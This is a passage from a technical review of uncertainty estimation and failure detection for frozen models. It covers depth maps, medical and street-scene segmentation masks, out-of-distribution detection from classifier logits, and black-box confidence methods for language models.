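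**DIDO.** Yu and colleagues train two estimators side by side. One predicts the size of the error at each pixel. The other, DIDO, sorts the pixels of each training image into 32 equal groups, from the smallest errors to the largest, and predicts a Dirichlet distribution over the groups. Its uncertainty score is 32 divided by the sum of the distribution's parameters.

DIDO can't learn whether the errors in an image are large or small overall, because every image has the same number of pixels in each group, whether its errors are a few centimetres or many metres. Yu and colleagues found that DIDO's predicted group was worse at ranking errors on ordinary street images than the estimator trained on error sizes, and that the difference grew when they corrupted the images.

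DIDO was far better, however, at detecting unfamiliar scenes. Yu and colleagues fitted several versions of the auxiliary network to the same frozen depth model, using the same street images and no images of rooms. The versions trained on error sizes detected indoor scenes with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.81, while DIDO reached 0.98. Every version received the same information, so the choice of loss and final layers made a large difference.

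The age estimation results show that this success isn't guaranteed. The frozen model estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. DIDO had an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting house numbers, handwritten digits, clothes, and animals and vehicles, but only 0.56 for photographs of pets. Yu and colleagues suggest that pets have features similar to those of human faces. The estimator trained on error sizes reached 0.83 on the pets. Tests without the pet photographs would have favored DIDO and missed this failure.

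### Newer methods

Some newer methods don't have to learn how uncertainty should behave on unfamiliar data. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, replace the activation functions inside a frozen network with *Gaussian processes*, statistical models whose variance normally grows with distance from stored examples, which here are the network's internal activations on its training data. The mean of each Gaussian process matches the original activation function exactly, so the network's predictions don't change. The method matched or outperformed other methods for frozen networks in both calibration and OOD detection. Its uncertainty rises away from the training data by design, whereas in Proposition 1 an auxiliary network was meant to learn this behavior. However, the method requires access to the network's internals.

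*UfM* (2026) needs only the depths that a frozen network predicts for a series of images from a moving camera. It compares the distances predicted for the same surface from different positions and treats disagreement as uncertainty. It requires no training or labels. On 100 indoor sequences, it gave useful uncertainty estimates for Depth Anything V2. These were often well calibrated, but calibration was poor in at least one sequence. Errors that remain consistent as the camera moves would produce no disagreement.

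*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes APRICOT, which applies an approach like IO-CUE's to language models. APRICOT is an auxiliary model that receives only a question and the language model's answer. Its developers group similar questions and train it to predict the share that the language model answers correctly in each group. It can therefore learn which kinds of question the language model tends to get wrong, but only for kinds in its training data. For a new kind, it has to extrapolate, as IO-CUE does when it has learned from mirrored rooms and receives a street.

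## Do depth maps and segmentation masks reveal more than single numbers?

BayesCap and IO-CUE take whole depth maps as input, which provide more information for detecting errors than most outputs do. A network that estimates age from a photograph returns one number, and 40 looks normal whether the photograph shows a person or a cat. A *structured output* such as a depth map has thousands of values, which are related in correct answers. Roads and walls are smooth, organs are closed shapes, and a chest scan contains one heart. A wrong answer may break these patterns even if each value looks normal.

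A *segmentation mask*, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, can illustrate this. Suppose the object is a 3 × 3 pixel square in the top left corner of a 6 × 6 image. The table compares three predictions by their *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the number of pixels that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the sum of their sizes. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

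| Predicted mask | Pixels | Connected regions | Length of outline | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct square | 9 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Nine isolated pixels, four of them in the square | 9 | 9 | 36 | 0.44 |
| A square in the bottom right corner | 9 | 1 | 12 | 0 |

An estimator given only the area would receive the number 9 each time. The full mask shows that the scattered prediction is wrong. There are about 94 million ways to choose nine pixels out of 36, and only 16 of them form a 3 × 3 square, so if correct masks are always squares, a random error will almost certainly be visible. The square in the wrong corner is the worst prediction of the three, but it passes every test of shape because it is one of those 16 squares, 15 of which are wrong for any given image.

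### Comparing a mask with correct shapes

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *An Alarm System for Segmentation Algorithm Based on Shape Model*, built an output-only estimator for masks of the pancreas in CT scans. It works in three steps:

1. Train a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it, on correct masks only.
2. Pass a predicted mask through the autoencoder and compute the Dice coefficient between the mask and its reconstruction. The autoencoder has only learned to rebuild normal pancreases, so it turns a misshapen mask into something more like a pancreas, and the two no longer match.
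3. Convert this "fake Dice" into an estimate of the real one with a straight line fitted to earlier predictions.

The autoencoder has to compress masks heavily for the alarm to work. When it compressed each mask to 128 numbers, it rebuilt correct masks with an average Dice of 0.76, and the alarm worked best. With 1,024 numbers, the reconstructions were better but the alarm was slightly worse. With 10,000, the autoencoder copied almost any mask, so good and bad predictions looked the same.

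Liu and colleagues fitted everything to scans from one hospital, then tested it on new scans from that hospital and on two other collections. The segmentation network's average Dice was 0.82 at the first hospital, but 0.57 and 0.66 on the other collections. The alarm's estimates of the Dice were off by an average of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.05, in the same order. The better of two methods based on the network's own uncertainty was off by 0.04, 0.12 and 0.09. The alarm therefore detected errors caused by a real shift without any labelled examples of that shift. Mean-variance networks often failed to do this.

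Liu and colleagues' method crops and centres each mask before scoring it, so a pancreas-shaped mask gets the same score wherever in the body it lies. The method also needs an object with a typical shape. For pancreatic tumours, the correlation between estimated and real Dice was only 0.60, although this was still better than the alternatives. Many predicted tumours didn't overlap the real one at all, and Liu and colleagues note that such cases are hard to recognise from the mask alone.

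### Reading the probabilities region by region

Most segmentation networks also give each pixel a probability for every class. *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Colling and colleagues, 2018) presents MetaSeg, which combines these probabilities with simple measures of shape. MetaSeg splits the predicted mask into connected segments and describes each one by its size, boundary length, predicted class, and how evenly the probabilities are spread across classes in its interior and along its edge. Edges need separate treatment because the probabilities there are nearly always split between classes, even when the segment is correct.

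One of the features is the size of a segment divided by the number of its boundary pixels. A 10 × 10 square has 36 boundary pixels and a ratio of 2.8, while a thin strip or an isolated pixel has a ratio of 1. In the weaker of two networks that label street scenes, this ratio alone had a correlation of 0.71 with segment quality. Rottmann and colleagues measured quality by a version of *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers.

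They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a segment overlaps any real object of its class. For the stronger network, about 11,300 of 45,200 segments had no such overlap. The regression detected these with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the average entropy of the segment's probabilities. A linear regression on all the features explained 75% of the variation in IoU, compared with 49% for entropy alone. On brain tumours, entropy alone already explained 77%, so using all the features brought a smaller gain, to 84%.

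Rottmann and colleagues fitted and tested MetaSeg on random halves of the same data, so these results don't measure its performance under distribution shift. MetaSeg also scores only the segments that the network predicts, so it can't flag a pedestrian that the network misses completely. A later version, described in *MetaFusion* (2019), adds a feature describing the area around each segment, which could reveal errors such as a predicted pedestrian surrounded by sky.

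Shift weakens the signal from individual pixels. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment in which mild noise and blur lowered the AUROC of a segmenter's pixel uncertainties for finding wrong pixels from 0.77 to 0.65. Under strong noise and blur, the AUROC was 0.66, while the segmenter's average Dice fell from 0.76 to 0.19. The uncertainties were still somewhat informative after the segmenter had failed almost completely, but by then most pixels were wrong, and the uncertainties couldn't efficiently pick out the few correct ones.

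### Models that grade their own masks

Some segmentation models estimate the quality of their own masks. *Segment Anything* (2023) introduced SAM, a model that outlines whatever object a user points at. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM produces several masks and ranks them by their predicted IoU. The predictions come from a small extra part of the network, the *IoU head*, trained with a squared-error loss against the true IoU. *Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) had earlier used a similar head, which takes as input the predicted mask and the model's internal features of the image. Both heads are feature-aware estimators, trained along with the model whose masks they score.

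SAM's predicted IoU, its own score for each mask, is a rough guide to the mask's quality. *UncertainSAM* (2025) reports correlations between predicted and true IoU of 0.35 to 0.46 for three sizes of the model on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. An estimator added and trained afterwards reached 0.72 to 0.76, so the model contained much more information about its errors than its own score showed. *SAMRefiner* (2025) found that choosing the mask with the highest predicted IoU gave worse results than choosing the mask that was actually best. It attributes this to the fact that the part of the model that predicts IoU was never trained on the objects the user has in mind. For example, a perfect outline of a shirt should score highly as an outline, even if the user wanted the whole person.

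### Training on the prediction

*Reverse classification accuracy* (RCA) tests a mask by using it as teaching material. Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, proceed as follows:

1. The frozen model segments a new image.
2. A second segmenter learns from this single image, with the predicted mask as the supposed truth.
3. The second segmenter marks the same organ in a set of reference images for which the correct masks are known.
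4. The highest Dice it achieves on any reference image serves as the estimate for the original mask.

The highest value works better than the average because a segmenter trained on one image can be expected to succeed only on similar ones. Since RCA uses the image as well as the mask, it can catch some errors that a shape model misses. If the frozen model marks the spleen as the liver, the outline may look believable. But the second segmenter will then mark spleens in the reference images, where the correct masks show livers, and its Dice score will be close to zero.

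Valindria and colleagues tested RCA on whole-body scans of 35 healthy volunteers, with 15 organs and bones in each. In the best version, step 2 deforms the new image to match a reference image and carries the mask along, instead of training a network. For three segmentation methods, its estimates had correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 with the real Dice and were off by 0.05 to 0.07 on average.

These correlations somewhat overstate how well the estimators work. They combine large organs that are easy to segment with small ones that are hard, so an estimator could do fairly well from the organ's identity alone. One segmenter also left many adrenal glands entirely unmarked, and empty masks are easy to grade. Without the cases whose real Dice was zero, the correlation for that segmenter fell from 0.97 to 0.89. RCA also overrated bad bladder masks, because the bladder is so bright in these scans that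 the second segmenter could learn to find it even from a bad mask.

Matching images this way takes about a minute per case. *ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with models that can imitate a single example without any training, which takes less than a second. For cell nuclei, where matching images failed completely, one of these models reached a correlation of 0.76. Cosarinsky and colleagues also compute intervals that should contain the real Dice 90% of the time. Across ten datasets, the intervals contained it 82% to 96% of the time. They attribute this variation to differences between the data used to set the intervals and the test data, because coverage did reach 90% when they drew both from the same distribution.

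### One output or several?

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer et al., 2024) compared these approaches on six tasks, five of which had shifts such as new hospitals, new scanners or a different mix of tumours. To score each approach, it sorted the cases from most to least trusted, calculated the mean error (1 − Dice) of the cases kept at each possible cut-off, and averaged those means. If two masks have errors of 0.1 and 0.5, trusting the better mask more gives (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2, while trusting the worse one more gives (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4.

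The most reliable method averaged the Dice between every pair of masks from an ensemble of five networks, so a low value meant that the networks disagreed. Applying the same measure to several Monte Carlo dropout runs of one network came a close second. A network trained to predict the Dice from the image and mask was often third, but did badly on two tasks. The results of methods that use a single output, including a shape model like Liu and colleagues', depended heavily on the task. On kidney tumours and Covid-19 lesions, the ensemble's average error was more than 0.1 lower than that of a single network judged by its average entropy.

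Zenk and colleagues also tried a method similar to MetaSeg for whole scans, using five features, including the mask's size and number of separate pieces. It outperformed average entropy in most tasks but failed badly on prostate scans, which had only 26 examples for training and validation.

A newer comparison gives more favorable results for single outputs. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) describe each mask by a few measures of shape, such as roundness, flatness and maximum diameter. Their first score is how far these measures are from those of correct masks in the training data, adjusted for how much the measures normally vary. Their second score is the distance between features that DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, computes from the image with the mask drawn on it. Neither score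 needs examples of the shift.

The scores were tested on prostate scans from five new hospitals and hippocampus scans from two new groups of patients. The table shows how far each method's average error was above that of a perfect ordering within each hospital or group, so lower values are better.

| Method | What it receives | Prostate | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape distance | One mask | 0.028 | 0.026 |
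| DINOv3 distance | One mask and the image | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| RCA | One mask, the image and labelled reference images | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Five masks | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| DINOv3 distance, image only | The image | 0.073 | 0.029 |

On the prostate scans, the shape of a single mask indicated errors as well as the disagreement between an ensemble's five masks did. Shape scored slightly higher, but with only 86 scans the difference could easily be chance. On the hippocampus, the ensemble was clearly better. A single output can therefore match several in favourable cases, but both organs have a typical shape, and Joham and colleagues expect shape to help less with lesions. The single mask was also a majority vote of five networks, which may have removed some irregularities that one model's mask would contain.

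Ranking scans within each hospital matters because the segmenter's average Dice ranged from 0.18 at one new hospital to 0.89 at another. A detector that only recognised the hospital could rank all the scans quite well without telling good masks from bad ones at any single site. Zenk and colleagues also found that detecting unfamiliar scans isn't the same as detecting errors. A score based on the segmenter's internal features was the best at detecting shifted scans on most tasks, but it wasn't among the best at finding failures.

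One frozen model can also produce several outputs for the same scan. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) replaces the statistics of a new scan's internal features with those of various training scans, and ranks cases by how much the mask changes. This requires access to the model's internals.

### Plausible but wrong

All the methods that use a single mask fail when the prediction looks right but is wrong, like the square in the wrong corner. Comparing several masks doesn't always help. In one of Zenk and colleagues' kidney scans, the ensemble marked an extra kidney, and its members agreed, so measuring their disagreement didn't reveal the error. Labeling errors can also go undetected. *TAG* (2026) examines SAM3, a later relative of SAM that also assigns categories to objects. Keeping SAM3's predicted regions but correcting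 their categories raised the average IoU on a standard set of scenes by 47 percentage points. Many of the outlines were usable, so their shape would not have shown that the labels were wrong.

Errors are probably harder to spot in depth maps than in organ masks, because rooms and streets have no standard shape to compare the map against. A map with the wrong overall scale can be as smooth as a correct one, and a reflection in a mirror can appear in the map as a neat but nonexistent room behind the wall.

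Training a model to produce plausible masks makes plausible-looking errors more common. Suppose a scan is so unclear that an organ could equally well be in either of two places. A model with calibrated pixel probabilities assigns 50% to both places, which looks visibly odd. If training also penalises masks that don't look like one organ, the model gets a lower loss by choosing one place. Half of its masks for such scans are then completely wrong, though they look as good as the correct ones. In the extreme case, the predicted masks on unfamiliar scans have exactly the same distribution as correct masks on familiar ones, and by the data-processing bound, no detector that uses only the outputs can do better than guessing.

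Liu and colleagues' autoencoder shows how easily this could happen. It turns misshapen masks into normal-looking ones, and the alarm relies on the difference between the two. If a developer used the reconstruction as the final output, the masks would look better, but the alarm would lose most of its signal. Routine cleaning can have the same effect. Zenk and colleagues point out that keeping only the largest connected region would have removed some errors in heart scans, but stray fragments are also a sign that the network is performing poorly, so a shape alarm should be run on the mask before cleaning. None of these benchmarks compares segmenters trained with and without a penalty for implausible masks, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

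The image contains evidence that the mask lacks, such as where the organ is. Marcianò, Chaptoukaev and colleagues measured how much using the image helps on 12 datasets in *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs* (2025). Two methods that used only the mask had average correlations of 0.21 and 0.62 with the real Dice score, while two that also used the image reached 0.77 and 0.89. The best, their own nnQC, estimates the correct mask for the image and compares the predicted mask with it. It also receives the position of each slice in the scan, because an organ's correct outline changes from slice to slice. For the liver, the correlation was 0.66 with neither addition, 0.72 with the image alone, 0.85 with the position alone and 0.80 with both, although the average error was lowest with both.

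Marcianò and colleagues made the bad masks by shrinking or enlarging correct ones, cutting holes in them and adding blobs. A shrunken mask often still looks like an organ, which may be why the mask-only methods did so badly. Zenk and colleagues object to such tests because they can emphasise failures that no real segmenter produces. In Joham and colleagues' comparison, which used real failures, giving methods the image as well as the mask made no reliable difference.

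Using the image can also make the estimate worse under shift, because the image is the part that has changed. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict the Dice directly from the mask, and adding the scan increased its average error on all three collections, even at the original hospital, where it rose from 0.06 to 0.12. They suspect that the complexity of the scans made the prediction harder. Both nnQC and the DINOv3 score use networks pretrained on large collections, so they don't have to learn to interpret images from a few scans. Even with pretraining, the error depends on which parts of the image the score uses. On the prostate scans, DINOv3's excess error was 0.073 with the whole image and 0.077 with the mask drawn on it, but it fell to 0.030 when the score also gave weight only to the parts of the image that the mask covered.

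## How well do class probabilities and logits flag unfamiliar inputs?

An image classifier gives a single set of class probabilities for the whole photograph, so its output has no outline or smoothness to inspect, unlike a segmentation network's. Researchers have still proposed many ways to use these probabilities to flag unfamiliar inputs.

The final layer of a classifier computes a *logit* for each class, a number that can take any positive or negative value. The *softmax* function then turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

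p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

Four common scores use these numbers:

- The *maximum probability* is the largest p_k. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- *Entropy* measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. A high value is suspicious.
- The *maximum logit* is the largest z_k, before the softmax. A low value is suspicious.
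- The *energy* is −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed treating a high energy as a sign of unfamiliarity.

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives one photograph the logits 10, 8 and 6, and another the logits 4, 2 and 0.

| | Logits 10, 8, 6 | Logits 4, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
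| Maximum probability | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Entropy | 0.64 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 4 |
| Energy | −10.14 | −4.14 |

Subtracting 6 from every logit divides every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and their common level is lost. The scores are linked by the equation

log(maximum probability) = maximum logit + energy,

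which gives −0.14 for both photographs. Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that familiar images tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels much of the signal.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compares an image from CIFAR-10, on which its classifier was trained, with a photograph of a house number. The maximum probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11. Detection depends on the order of the scores, and both scores put these two images in the right order, so the wider gap in energy is no advantage here. Over six datasets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of maximum probability reduced the average FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC hardly changed, rising from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell for textures and house numbers.

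The lost common level may not explain the improvement either. Training minimises −log p for the correct class, and adding 6 to every logit leaves this loss unchanged. Its gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the final layer's weights across classes. Weight decay shrinks that average towards zero. If it reaches zero, the logits of every input also average zero, and the full set of probabilities determines them. Both photographs in the table would then have the logits 2, 0 and −2. In such a network, energy can outperform the maximum probability only by using the same information differently.

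### Confidence far from the training data

Far from the training data, a logit in a ReLU network changes linearly, as a predicted variance does. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this drives one class's probability toward 1 as an input is multiplied by a growing number α. The network eventually stays within one linear piece, where each logit equals α times a slope, plus a constant, so the logit with the highest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin.

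For example, if two logits are 2α and α, the larger probability is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. The theorem holds in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a linear piece, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, so the network still reaches the same confidence, but further from the data. The maximum logit and the energy don't help in this example. They are 2α and roughly −2α, so by both measures the input looks more familiar the further it is from the data. They would flag it as unfamiliar only if all the logits fell.

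Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. The theorem also doesn't apply to every classifier. They analysed radial basis function networks too, whose logits approach zero as the input moves away from stored points, so that each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Overconfidence far from the data therefore comes from the architecture, and a classifier can in principle avoid it.

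### Several labels fit, or none does

Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about which label fits doesn't show whether any label fits. This objection also applies to inputs much closer to the training data. A model might spread probability evenly because several labels fit or because none does, and it might concentrate probability on one label only because that label fits less badly than the rest.

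Li and colleagues tested the first half of this argument on ImageNet, where many photographs show objects from more than one class. A photograph of a desk might show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, so a classifier that has to choose one label has good reason to be uncertain. They used human annotations to find such images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. Scores based on uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, even though the photographs with several labels came from the training distribution.

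Models can also classify unfamiliar images confidently. On photographs of striped patterns, which match no ImageNet class, all the output scores performed about as well as guessing. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on cars and trucks and showed it dogs. The classifier confidently labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was distributed almost exactly as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

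One test covered 14 ImageNet classifiers and used unfamiliar images from ImageNet-OOD, textures, and a collection of plants and animals. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the maximum probability accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average, and each of the other three scores accepted more than 60%. A score that ignored the image would accept 95%, so the outputs did contain some information about whether an image was familiar. The amount varied by dataset, and for textures the maximum logit accepted 49% on average.

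The scores did worse on text. BART, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was right 96% of the time on familiar examples. When Li and colleagues gave it sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, all four scores failed to flag 95% or 96% of them as unfamiliar, which is no better than guessing at this threshold. The scores missed 83% to 88% of the examples from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles.

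However, SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so this is a covariate shift, and accepting an unfamiliar pair does harm only if BART gives a wrong answer. Li and colleagues stress that users often want a model to handle such shifts instead of flagging them. Developers design classifiers to give the same answer when an object moves or the picture becomes noisy, which makes those answers less useful for detecting the change. The striped patterns and the dogs are stronger evidence against output scores, since every label the classifier could give them was wrong.

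### A ceiling set by the features

A better formula for combining the logits might solve the problem if the classifier had kept the necessary information. To test whether it had, Li and colleagues trained a second classifier, an *oracle*, to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using the internal features from which a frozen classifier computes its logits. Unlike a real detector, the oracle was trained on examples from both groups. They then measured its AUROC on new images from the same groups.

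Each logit is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant, so by the data-processing bound, no score computed from the outputs can separate the two groups better than the best possible score computed from the features. Even for the largest model Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, so it rated the unfamiliar image as more familiar than the familiar one in over 5% of pairs.

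Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong. Their oracle is a linear classifier, and a more flexible classifier might reduce the error by using a curved boundary. The limit also doesn't apply to detectors that examine the photograph itself.

For every model in this comparison, the best of six existing scores fell short of the oracle, so the features contained information that the scores didn't use. Much of the difficulty was in choosing which directions in the feature space to keep. A score based on distances between features improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose them. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures, plants and animals, so someone without examples of the shift wouldn't know which directions to choose.

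### Training on outliers

Developers who can still change the weights can supply such examples. *Outlier exposure* adds a set of unrelated images to the training data and minimises

loss on familiar images + α · (loss on outliers, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target).

The second term trains the classifier to be uncertain about outliers, and α sets its weight. When Liu, Owens and colleagues applied this method to their CIFAR-10 classifier, with unlabelled web images as outliers, the average FPR95 of the maximum probability fell from 51% to 8.5%. Their own version, which pushes the energy of familiar images below one limit and that of outliers above another, reduced the average FPR95 to 3.3%. The training outliers did not come from any of the six test datasets, so the improvement extended to new kinds of image.

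Li and colleagues found drawbacks to training with outliers that those figures don't show. They also used CIFAR-10, with outliers from another collection of small photographs. Detection improved on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The training lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on covariate shifts, such as corrupted images of the same ten classes. It also lowered accuracy on familiar images. Liu, Owens and colleagues reported little change there, perhaps partly because they adjusted an existing classifier for 10 passes through the data, while Li and colleagues trained with outliers for 100.

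Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It assigned bottles and cans to that class, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Harder and cleaner benchmarks

Benchmarks can make detectors look worse than they are if some of the supposedly unfamiliar images contain familiar objects. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven popular OOD datasets with versions from which other researchers had removed every image containing an ImageNet object. For one strong classifier, EVA02-L, the average FPR95 of the best detector on each dataset fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. On textures, the best detector's FPR95 fell from 21.2% to 9.7%. Some of the texture images judged familiar in Li and colleagues'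 tests may therefore have contained ImageNet objects. This is less of a concern for ImageNet-OOD, because its makers inspected every image.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one benchmark's supposedly unfamiliar data included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper responds directly to Li and colleagues, describes its result as complementary to theirs, and reports a similar gap between detectors with and without access to OOD examples.

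Benchmarks can also be too easy if the unfamiliar photographs come from a different source and differ in style as well as content. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by searching ImageNet's own validation set for labelling errors. They found 655 photographs that belong to none of the thousand classes, including one of a small fish, a Denison barb, labelled as an electric ray. ImageNet's collectors had mistaken the objects in these photographs for known classes, so the photographs are close to the training data in both style and content.

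All 21 detectors, on each of the eight classifiers tested, accepted at least 64.4% of the 655 unfamiliar images as familiar. For each classifier, the best of five output scores, which use only the logits or probabilities, came within 0.1 to 6.4 percentage points of the best detector of any kind. Output scores were therefore competitive on this benchmark, mainly because the other detectors also did badly. No output score was consistently best. For EVA02-L, energy did better than the maximum probability on FPR95 (67.2% against 70.5%) but worse on AUROC (0.689 against 0.744).

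In a further experiment, Rozumnyi and colleagues used models trained to match images with text, which can compare a photograph with any list of names. The softmax can then include names outside the thousand classes, and a photograph counts as unfamiliar if too much of the total probability goes to those names. For the model SigLIP2-g, the best score using only the thousand class names had an FPR95 of 71.8%. Adding about 20,000 names that a language model had suggested as similar to the known classes reduced it to 51.3%, and adding the correct names of the unfamiliar objects reduced it to 6.0%. The model could distinguish a Denison barb from an electric ray, but the detector relied on having "Denison barb" in the list of names.

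### Larger models and better training

Pretraining on larger collections generally helps. In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit missed 80% of unfamiliar images for a standard network, ResNet-50, but 45% for the largest version of DINOv2. Some of the gains reported for other models arise because the models had already trained on the collection that supplies the test images. ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which many classifiers train before learning the thousand ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for such classifiers although their accuracy barely changed.

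Rozumnyi and colleagues report figures that help separate the two effects. They compared ResNet-50 with EVA02-L, which was trained on ImageNet-21k, and DINOv3-7B, which was trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. The table gives the FPR95 of the best of the 21 detectors in each case, including detectors that use internal features. NINCO is another dataset that its makers checked for ImageNet objects.

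| Classifier | ImageNet-OOD | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 59.4% | 80.2% |
| EVA02-L | 18.8% | 16.9% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 38.4% | 18.1% | 64.4% |

The two large models perform almost equally well on NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k, but EVA02-L does much better on ImageNet-OOD, probably in part because its pretraining data included those classes. Both models still beat ResNet-50 on every dataset, so pretraining also has a benefit that doesn't depend on this overlap.

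Higher accuracy alone is a less reliable guide to how well a classifier detects unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the accuracy of the original version, and then declined slightly. Newer training methods, such as blending two photographs and their labels, made the classifiers more accurate but narrowed the range of their maximum logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. A logit score that works on one classifier may therefore do badly on another with the same architecture and training images.

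### Catching wrong answers

Many users want to know whether to trust a classifier's answer and don't need to know whether the input is unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues argue that safety monitors should also be judged by whether they show which answers to trust. The classifier's uncertainty about which label fits is relevant here because an image with several plausible labels is easy to get wrong.

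Krumpl and colleagues measured both abilities, comparing the maximum probability with GRAM, a score based on statistics of the features in many layers of the network. The table gives typical AUROCs over their 56 models.

| Task | Maximum probability | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly vs wrongly classified familiar images | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Correctly classified familiar vs unfamiliar images | 0.91 | 0.90 |
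| Wrongly classified familiar vs unfamiliar images | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Only the first two rows matter to someone who wants to reject wrong answers. The maximum probability does poorly in the last row because it often gives misclassified familiar images scores as low as those of unfamiliar ones, but they should reject both groups anyway. If half of the wrong answers are on familiar images and half on unfamiliar ones, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers is the average of the first two rows, 0.88 for the maximum probability and 0.70 for GRAM. The maximum probability scores higher in both rows, so it also scores higher for any other mixture.

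The ranking changes when the goal is to find new classes, perhaps to collect training data for them. If the classifier gets 76% of familiar images right, the maximum probability detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of about 0.76 × 0.91 + 0.24 × 0.68 = 0.85, compared with 0.90 for GRAM. The less accurate the classifier is, the harder it is to tell new classes from its mistakes on familiar images. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found this problem in classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. Most of their mistakes on familiar images had low confidence, and the energies of these mistakes overlapped with those of unfamiliar images.

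In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet and found the same contrast. A single ordinary ResNet-50 was highly competitive at identifying which predictions to reject, but an ensemble and several other methods clearly outperformed it at detecting textures, plants and animals as unfamiliar. These results support Li and colleagues' distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty, but they also show that the kind a classifier does express is useful.

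### Language models

Large language models also compute logits, one at each step for every *token* (a word or part of a word) in their vocabulary, and a softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. Low probabilities are ambiguous here too, because a model may divide its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", even when no other answer is likely.

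Many commercial services return only text, without token probabilities, so *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compares 24 methods that need only the text, on four models and four question-answering settings. No method was best throughout, but those that compared several candidate answers generally did well. One method prompts the model for candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, and includes "None of the above", an option that an image classifier's softmax lacks. According to the paper, however, a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than its knowledge. The comparison leaves out methods that use token probabilities, so it doesn't show how well those probabilities would flag wrong answers or unfamiliar questions.

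## Can the outputs on a whole batch reveal a shift or a fall in accuracy?

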